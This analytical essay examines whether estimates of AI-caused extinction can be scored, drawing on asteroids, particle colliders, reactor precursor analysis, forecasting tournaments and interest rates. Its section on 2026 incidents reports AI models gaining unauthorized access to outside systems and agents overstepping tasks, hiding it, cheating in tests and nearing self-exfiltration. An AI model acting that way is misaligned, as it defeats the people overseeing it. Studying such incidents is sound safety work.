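No asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe has struck in recorded history, but scientists have estimated how often such impacts occur. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe asteroid impacts as an exception among existential risks, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones.

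The extrapolation works because frequency falls steadily with energy. Impacts that release at least as much energy as a thousand tons of TNT happen about four times a year, and they become about eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. After four tenfold increases, the energy is ten million tons, roughly the size of the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, and impacts happen about once every thousand years. After eight, the asteroid is about a kilometre across, which might cause a global catastrophe, and impacts happen about once every four million years.

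A small error in the slope makes a large difference after eight steps. If impacts became six times rarer with each step instead of eight, kilometre-wide asteroids would strike about every 400,000 years. Astronomers can check the extrapolation separately by counting the large asteroids that cross Earth's orbit and working out how often they should hit us, which gives roughly one impact every half a million years. The extrapolation was wrong by a factor of about eight, which is reasonably close for a method that starts from explosions a hundred million times smaller.

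Astronomers have found nearly all the kilometre-wide asteroids near Earth and calculated their orbits, and none is due to hit us in the next century. Those orbits give a better estimate of the probability of an impact this century than the long-run average does.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of this carries over to AI, because asteroids are a purely physical system, while the risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it. Some forecasters have tried to model the technology by assuming that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such a system. Extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones makes sense because a large asteroid does the same thing with more energy. Someone could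 also plot AI accidents by the damage they caused and extend the line, but a superintelligent AI that escaped human control would be a different kind of problem from a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

### When the argument may be wrong

Critics suggested that two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a form of matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. From this they calculated that the American collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing the dangerous matter.

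Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of disaster itself, we have to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the report's own estimate adds only about one in a billion. The reader should therefore put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

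A one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The argument for the American collider's safety had about thirty steps. If each had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the argument was used to calculate. Physicists also make mistakes when a great deal depends on the answer. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the test produced 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

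Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the collider argument. It ignored the anthropic shadow, the absence from our records of any disaster that nobody would have survived. They redid the calculation in a way that avoids the problem and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. But if Thomas is right that survival does count as evidence, the original reasoning was sound on this point.

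The colliders' record can't settle how likely a disaster is, because twenty-five years without one would favour a risk of one in a trillion per year over one in a million by a factor of only 1.000025. The important checks came from people rereading the argument behind the risk estimate.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the Geneva collider's safety analysis put the risk of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but finds that no physicist had published a figure. By the formula, anyone who accepts 10⁻⁴⁰ as the actual risk must be almost inconceivably sure of the physics. The published analysis is more persuasive than the number because it gives three lines of defence. First, the tiny black holes a collider might make should evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would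 have left similar ones trapped in the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. Third, if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

The formula also casts doubt on the smallest figures in the *Reactor Safety Study*, such as one in a billion per reactor-year for an accident that killed 3,300 people. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the engineers had missed an important path to such an accident, and a one in ten thousand yearly risk of one if they had, should have put the yearly risk at one in a million.

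Very low AI forecasts have the same problem. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI-caused extinction by 2030 a one in a million chance. If there was a 1% chance that their reasoning was badly wrong, and in that case a 0.1% risk of extinction, the figure should have been about ten times higher. Larger estimates are less sensitive to this. If the AI experts' 3% by 2100 had a 10% chance of resting on a mistake, and the true risk in that case was between 0% and 20%, the corrected figure would be between 2.7% and 4.7%. As Ord and colleagues note, doubt about the argument pushes very low estimates up and very high ones down. A forecaster who gives 70% should usually move towards the middle to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

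### Scoring near misses

Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk model against the smaller, more common accidents it also predicts. The NRC has done something similar since 1979 by studying precursors, incidents that could have led to a meltdown. For each one, its analysts start from what went wrong and use the event trees to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. In the invented example above, a burst pipe that the emergency pumps handled would have had a 2% chance of becoming a meltdown, because the pipe had already burst and only the cooling still had to fail.

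The NRC counts an incident as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's analysts scored the plant's condition at about six in a thousand.

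Adding up the scores and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimate of the meltdown rate. Suppose that over 200 reactor-years there are 20 incidents that each score one in ten thousand and two that each score four in a thousand. The total is 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.01, which gives a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If we knew only that there were no meltdowns in those 200 reactor-years, we could only doubt rates above about 1 in 67. We can therefore learn much more from near misses than from outcomes, provided the event trees are right about the remaining steps. A path to meltdown that the engineers never thought of gets no score until something goes wrong on it.

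NASA's managers also had near misses, but took them as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's rocket joints on several flights before Challenger. Since the rockets had survived, officials treated the damage as acceptable. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, and compared the officials' reasoning to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

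### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies have recently begun to publish reports of incidents that might serve as precursors. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems, and it added a fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and came with six reports. By 16 October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents, dating from January to 6 October (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

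To turn these 23 incidents into a rate, we would need to know how many chances there were for one to happen. The NRC can divide by reactor-years, but AI has no agreed unit, and the rate depends heavily on which one we choose. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three and the fourth, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower than the first, though both fairly describe what Anthropic searched. We can't calculate a rate from OpenAI's list of 19 incidents because we have no total to divide by.

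A rate would also need complete reporting. American reactor operators must by law report certain kinds of incident to the NRC, whereas OpenAI's scheme is voluntary. Its four newest incidents all happened in June, but the company didn't know about three of them until August or September. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained its fourth incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes another case, which OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about for weeks before the company confirmed it. The EU's code of practice for AI sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that incident did not clearly count as either. If the number of published incidents rises next year, AI systems may be misbehaving more, or companies may only be looking harder and admitting more.

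The closest equivalent to the NRC's scoring is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR rates each case on two four-tier scales, one for how far the agent overstepped its task and one for how much it tried to hide this. The tiers depend on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and tried to hide it to some degree. In none of the 44 did it effectively disable monitoring or erase the record, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also marks the cases that came close to what an AI would need to set up a small deployment of itself outside human control.

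METR's tiers rank incidents by severity, but they are not probabilities. Its list is also a selection. Eighteen of the cases come from its own tests, where it found more than 100 instances of cheating and kept the most interesting. Two came anonymously from companies, and the rest came from public documents. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

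The most important thing missing is an agreed chain of events leading from an incident to a catastrophe. The NRC can score a burst pipe because engineers broadly agree on what else would have to fail before the core melted, and they have data on how often those things fail. Suppose Dana thinks the 23 incidents each had, on average, a one in a thousand chance of growing into a catastrophe, while Eli thinks the chance was one in ten million. Dana's scores add up to 2.3% and Eli's to 0.00023%, so scoring the incidents would only restate their disagreement. They might agree on the earliest steps, such as whether an AI system could have kept running on outside computers if nobody had noticed, but no incident has reached the later steps that forecasters disagree about most.

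A company could at least publish the steps behind its own risk estimates, with a probability for each. Outsiders could then score the same incidents and see which step they disputed. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company already estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control.

Even an agreed chain would go out of date quickly. Reactors run for decades with much the same pumps and pipes, so one year's scores are a reasonable guide to the next. But one of OpenAI's June incidents involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and by October the company's flagship was GPT-6 Astra. A newer model may behave better, or it may be better at getting past safeguards that stopped the old one. Precursor scores for one generation of AI would apply to the next only if both fail in similar ways.

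## Can forecasters be scored before the outcome is known?

A forecaster who gives AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance can be scored only if humanity survives, and then only in 2100. Researchers have therefore tried comparing such forecasts with other people's forecasts, the forecaster's own answers to related questions, and the terms on which people bet, lend and borrow.

### Predicting the other forecasters

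In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. The organizers pay each member according to how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. If that median is 5%, a forecast of 6% earns more than one of 10%. The method needs no outcome, so it works for events in the distant future and for questions that no outcome could settle, such as how many people would have died under a policy that nobody adopted.

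The hope is that people who try to guess one another's answers will end up looking for the truth. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander explains this using a Schelling point, an answer that people who can't confer all choose because each expects the others to choose it. If all forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer they can find is the natural Schelling point.

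Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also settle on answers other than their best estimates. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three forecasters how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can guess zero without any work, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or build a careful model and arrive at 500 million. If all three win a prize when their answers match, they could settle on any of these numbers, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But suppose one of the three always builds the model and the other two know it. If they also expect anyone who builds a model to reach the same number, they have to build one too in order to match.

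Karger and colleagues also analyse a forecaster who cares about being right as well as about the prize. If α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize, her best report is

f = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to report) / (α + π).

If a forecaster's research is her only clue to what the others will find, she expects their reports to be about the same as her own estimate, so she reports that estimate honestly. A bigger prize makes her work harder, but she still reports her honest estimate.

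### How well it works when the answer is known

In June 2021 the researchers tried the method on questions that would soon settle. They asked 1,284 members of the public to give a central estimate and a range for each of ten quantities at the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to be told that prizes would go to those closest to the outcome, to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or to winners of a lottery. The table gives the median participant's error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

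| What the prize rewarded | Error in central estimate | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the outcome (17 superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on central estimates as people who tried to match the outcome. Over the whole range they did slightly worse, but still better than the lottery group.

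This was a favourable test because there were plenty of recent data on the subjects, and the superforecasters whom participants had to match were apparently competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. The superforecasters therefore had an incentive to be accurate regardless of what others thought, which forecasters of extinction by 2100 do not have.

In the summer of 2020 the researchers used the method on questions without known answers. Two teams of about a dozen people with excellent records predicted how each of 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place of contact tracing, but gave less support to the high place of a three-week stay-at-home order.

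The forecasters' agreement did not make their forecasts accurate. Their median for American deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. The method also didn't always produce honest answers. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference was usually small.

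### Reciprocal scoring and extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reciprocal scoring assumes forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder and have no easier way to predict what the others will say. They doubt that either assumption holds for AI extinction.

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the skeptical and concerned groups' median estimates were still 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of work. People who work hard on this question evidently don't arrive at the same answer. A skeptic who wanted to match the concerned group would have had to report a figure about 170 times her own, and she would have learned that figure by studying the group's opinions rather than AI.

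Forecasters can also now look up what earlier panels said, which gives them a Schelling point. Suppose the last published median was 5%, and new evidence leads every member of the panel to an estimate of 8%. Each member expects the others to stay at 5% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. By the formula above, each will report (8 + 3 × 5) / 4, or 5.75%. If each expects the others to report 5.75% in the next round, they will report 6.3%, and after four rounds they will still be at only 7%. A panel that had found no evidence would report 5% every time, and an outsider might mistake its members' agreement for knowledge.

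Karger and colleagues suggest safeguards such as keeping team membership secret and having judges rate the forecasters' written reasoning. These should discourage cheating and laziness, but they can't make people forget a published number.

The score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the other group's median is 0.38%, a forecaster who reports 0.01% has a squared error of 0.000014, and one who reports 1% has a squared error of 0.000038. The first is off by a factor of 38 and the second by a factor of less than three, but the first gets the better score. Organizers could fix this by scoring ratios instead of differences.

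The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers to questions about distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, whatever the cause. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own view is near the middle of the group will predict the middle well. Some evidence links skill at predicting other people's forecasts with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether the link extends to events decades away.

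Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward people based on how their answers compare with other people's. The best known, the psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and for their guess at how common each answer will be, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people guessed. Researchers have found that it makes people more honest in online surveys. But honest answers can still be wrong, and comparing the answers of people in a field won't reveal a bias they all share.

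Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommend using such scores to supplement ordinary ones. They would also use them to judge which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful. This second use seems better suited to AI risk, because a panel may be able to agree on whether an argument is worth reading even when it can't agree on a probability.

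### A share of votes is not a probability

Questions about other people's answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its LEAP panel what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario rather than a moderate or slow one. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. When the institute published the panel's first results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

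An expert who answers 23% may have almost any view about AI, depending on how she expects the panel to vote. If she expects the panel always to vote correctly and unanimously, her answer is also her probability of rapid progress. If she instead expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% to do so when it is not, her probability p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, which gives about 4%.

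| Share voting "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share voting "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an expert holds the views in the second row but gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute scores by squared error, so she should report the average share she expects, 36%. If it scored by absolute error instead, she should report 20%, because that is the more likely of the two shares.

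Readers pointed out the mistake on an online forum, and the institute corrected its wording. It defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count votes and score the answers. Ezra Karger, its research director, added that a panellist who is stubborn about AI may still be good at predicting what the others will say. The critics accepted the need for questions that can be scored but wanted the institute to ask for the experts' own probabilities as well. At least one superforecaster on the panel had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

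The dispute concerned one of 18 questions. It doesn't affect the panel's 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100, because the institute asked for that probability directly.

### Checking forecasters against themselves

Checkers can also compare a forecaster's answers with one another. The simplest check is whether the answers accumulate risk correctly over time. If an event has probability p each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, over a century. People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

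A forecaster's answers for different dates imply an average yearly risk for each period, though the risk from AI is unlikely to be the same every year. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction a 0.0001% chance by 2030 and a 0.38% chance by 2100, which implies a yearly risk about 430 times higher after 2030 than before it. For the AI experts, who gave 0.02% and 3%, it is about 17 times higher. The 2026 LEAP experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, which implies a nearly constant risk of between 0.06% and 0.09% a year.

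These patterns are all coherent, but each commits the forecasters to a claim they may not have intended. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable in the 2030s and 2040s, and thinks its danger comes from its capability, would need a reason to forecast an almost flat yearly risk, such as expecting safety methods to improve at the same pace. Checkers should put such questions to individual forecasters, because the median forecasts for different dates can come from different people.

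A reader of the forum post *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests showing forecasters what their answers imply and letting them revise. For instance, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% from any biological cause and 0.8% from natural pandemics would see that she is attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Several readers were surprised that these forecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely to kill everyone. Toby Ord had ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war in *The Precipice*, although he was estimating existential risk, which is broader than extinction.

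The worst failure of consistency came from the public survey that accompanied the tournament. When the institute asked for percentages, the median respondent put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median answers were 5% and 1 in 15 million.

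The two surveys used different examples as well as different formats, so we don't know which changed people's answers. People who see a percentage scale may think of numbers between 1 and 99, while people who have just read about lightning deaths may think of very small ones. Commenters proposed an experiment to separate the two effects, in which some people would see tiny risks written as percentages and others would see common events written as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The reader who suggested showing forecasters their implied shares also suggested asking for small probabilities in steps. A forecaster would first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 or between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down.

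These results are a good reason to ignore the public's estimates of extinction, since we can learn little about what people believe from a number that depends so heavily on the format. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, thought the format probably mattered less to the tournament's participants, but even a 6,000-fold shift, a hundredth of the size, would be far larger than the eightfold gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. The simplest way to find out how much the format matters to them would be to ask both groups in both formats.

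A forecaster who passes every consistency check can still be badly wrong. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1% and the risk by 2100 at 52% is consistent, and so is someone who puts them at 0.0001% and 0.007%. The nuclear proliferation experts in Tetlock's long-range study were more consistent and more accurate than the other forecasters, but researchers could measure their accuracy only because the outcomes were known.

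### Bets that pay in advance

People often trust betting markets because traders who are wrong lose money. They read the price of a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens as the probability of that event, much as de Finetti did. A market on extinction can't work this way because, as with the eclipse bet, nobody could collect the winnings.

A ticket that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives has a similar problem. A government bond that pays $1 in 2100 whatever happens differs from the ticket only if humanity dies out, and in that case the bond's dollar is worthless too. A buyer should therefore pay the same price for both, whether she thinks the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 70%. If safe investments earn 2% a year above inflation, that price is about 23 cents.

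One solution is a bet that pays the person predicting extinction upfront, so they can use the money before any catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

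The bet is effectively a loan that Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends. Repaying double after 13 years means paying interest of 5.5% a year above inflation. Whether this is a good deal for him depends on the rate at which he could otherwise borrow or invest. At 2%, his $100 would grow to $129 by 2030, so he breaks even when 200 × (1 − p) = 129, where p is the probability that the world ends. That gives a p of about 35%. At 0%, he breaks even when p is 50%. Someone with credit card debt at 15% should accept the loan even if he thinks the risk is zero.

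The terms are therefore weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than they seem. Caplan's side of the bet makes sense for anyone who puts the risk below about 35%, and nearly every published estimate is below that. Distinguishing between those estimates would require terms close to the ordinary interest rate. A lender who put the risk at 3% over 13 years would ask for only about 0.2 percentage points a year above that rate, and would probably worry more about the borrower defaulting. The stakes are also small, and few people would lend a large sum to a stranger who expects never to have to repay it.

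Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought bet their reputations. The schools would agree on a set of questions, and each would state beforehand how much each possible answer should change its views. Scorekeepers would then record whether each school changed its views as promised. This avoids the problem of collecting money, but it works only for questions that will be resolved while the participants are alive.

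### What interest rates can show

Lending and borrowing happen on an enormous scale every day, so interest rates might show what investors as a whole expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer. In either case they would lend only at higher interest rates. An economic rule of thumb, which descends from Frank Ramsey's work on saving, puts the real interest rate (the rate above inflation) at roughly

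impatience + yearly risk of death + γ × yearly growth in consumption,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2%. If everyone came to believe in a 3% yearly risk of extinction, it would rise to 5%.

In early 2023 long-term American government bonds paid less than 2% above inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from this that investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse. They accepted that investors could be mistaken, but thought anyone who disagreed with the market should say why.

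How much we can conclude depends on the estimate. The table shows how much several published estimates would raise interest rates if everybody believed them and the risk were the same every year.

| Estimate | Points added to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Williams: 70% within three years | 33 |
| Hubinger: 10% within a decade | 1.0 |
| AI safety leaders: 25% by 2100 | 0.4 |
| LEAP experts: 5% by 2100 | 0.07 |
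| AI experts in 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.04 |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005 |

Investors in 2023 clearly didn't hold a belief like the one in the first row. The effects in the last three rows would be too small to detect, because bond yields often move by more than 0.07 points in a single day. Interest rates can therefore indicate whether investors expect a large risk soon, but they can't distinguish the AI experts' forecasts from the superforecasters'.

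A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret. In the example above, a 3% yearly risk of extinction raises the real rate from 2% to 5%, but so does a rise in expected growth from 1% to 4% a year with no risk of extinction. An observer couldn't tell from the 5% rate whether investors feared extinction from AI or expected AI to speed up growth. Rates also rise when governments borrow more or central banks try to reduce inflation.

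Markets may also be slow to correct a mistaken estimate of extinction risk. If a company's shares are too cheap, an investor who notices can buy them and profit when the price rises. An investor who thinks others underestimate the risk of extinction can sell long-term bonds, but she profits only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise she can only borrow as much as her bank will lend and spend it now, and a few people doing that would hardly change interest rates.

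## What would make an unscored estimate fit to act on?

Governments can't wait until 2100 to learn whether 3% or 0.38% was the better forecast of AI-caused extinction. They have to decide now whether to restrict AI, pay for safety research or leave companies alone, so they need some other way to judge whether an estimate is good enough to act on.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers may forecast extinction and that private companies may find the forecasts useful, and object only to governments relying on them. A horse-racing tipster needn't explain his odds because people can ignore them, but people have to obey a law. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and they don't count a panel's median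 forecast as such a reason.

Their example is a rule against releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. People who build products on these open models would lose money. They could fairly ask why the government believed the AI experts' median of 3% and not the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the medians alone give no reason to prefer either group. The disagreement within each group is larger still. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold spread, compared with the eightfold gap between the two medians.

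Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave, and found that the participants weren't using quantitative models. Some suggested that AI might wipe us out by accident while cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with speculating like this, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anybody else's.

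Their principle protects the people a law would restrict, but people exposed to a danger haven't agreed to it either. If an openly released model helped someone start an epidemic, the victims could complain that the government had left them unprotected because of a contested belief that the risk was small. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a note that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule is defensible, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is, and a government that follows it will sometimes fail to act on a real danger.

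Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay raised a related objection, asking how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor promise the argument in a later essay, so in this one the claim is itself a forecast without a number. Defenders of forecasting naturally want to know how much restrictions would raise the risk.

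### Do the estimates run too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and from there it is easy to believe that the change might be for the worse. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that giving a high P(doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment.

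Suppose half of all AI researchers put the risk at 1% and half put it at 10%, and the worried half are three times as likely to answer a survey. The average among all researchers is 5.5%. Three-quarters of the answers will be 10%, so the survey's average will be 7.75%, a modest overstatement. The median is more sensitive to who responds, and will be 10% even though only half of all researchers put the risk that high. Neither figure shows which half is right, because who responds affects how often a view appears in the survey but not whether it is true.

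Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score inflates estimates, because it penalizes underestimates so harshly that an uncertain forecaster might report the high end of her range. This explanation is weaker, because she still maximizes her expected score by reporting her average. The log score also can't have inflated the tournament's figures for 2100, because the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers to those questions. They add that a track record can't reveal a habit of overestimating tiny risks, though it could if forecasters answered enough of the same questions.

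Other pressures push estimates down. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where expecting little change is usually right, and in 2022 they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates but find them less persuasive than the reasons to expect overestimates. Nobody has measured the net effect, so a government can't simply lower every estimate.

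### Words or numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They would rather experts stated their worry in words.

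Describing probabilities in words has also misled decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and then measure how much information such phrases lose.

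The researchers used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about world politics. They sorted the forecasts into the categories that intelligence analysts use, replaced each one with the middle of its category, and scored them again. With three categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened.

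| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories in the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three categories (low, moderate and high confidence) | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two categories ("we judge that" something is so, or not) | 31.4% | 562% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because they often gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding it to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest third, raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times worse. A few extreme questions raised the superforecasters' average losses, but their median loss when rounding to three categories was still 55%.

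This is good evidence that percentages carry information that is lost in words, at least for events about 76 days ahead, the average in this study. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. Half of the forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%, so the study mostly shows that people can tell 10% from 20%. Nobody has shown that they can tell 0.38% from 3%. If they can, the difference would be lost in words, because both figures fall into the lowest category on the US intelligence scale, which runs up to 5%.

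Numbers also let readers follow how forecasters change their minds. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 a 34% chance. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, commentators called an invasion unlikely or a distinct possibility, phrases a reader could hardly have combined into a trend.

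### When the disagreement changes the decision

Lina Khan's 15% sounded low to her because she had nothing to compare it with. A decision rule supplies the comparison. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L and has a probability p if the government does nothing. A measure costs C, whatever happens, and removes a share r of the risk. On average it saves p × r × L, so it is worth its cost if

p > C / (r × L).

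Suppose we value the loss at $1,000 trillion, or about $125,000 for everyone alive. A measure that costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth it if p is above 100 billion / (0.1 × 1,000 trillion), or 0.1%. The table compares this threshold, and those for some other measures, with the two medians for extinction by 2100.

| Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Threshold | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
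|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 50% | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 1% | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 10% | No | No |

The AI experts and the superforecasters would give different advice only in the third row. In the other rows, a government could act without settling their dispute. Even in the third row, it doesn't need to be sure that the experts are right. Under Lewis's averaging rule, if it gives the experts' 3% a weight of w and the superforecasters' 0.38% the remaining weight, it should use a probability of 0.38% + 2.62% × w, which exceeds 1% when w is above 24%.

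A government that turns down the third measure because the probability estimates are unreliable acts just as it would if it thought the risk was below 1%. A critic can still reasonably say that 1% is the wrong threshold, because the other quantities in the calculation are uncertain too.
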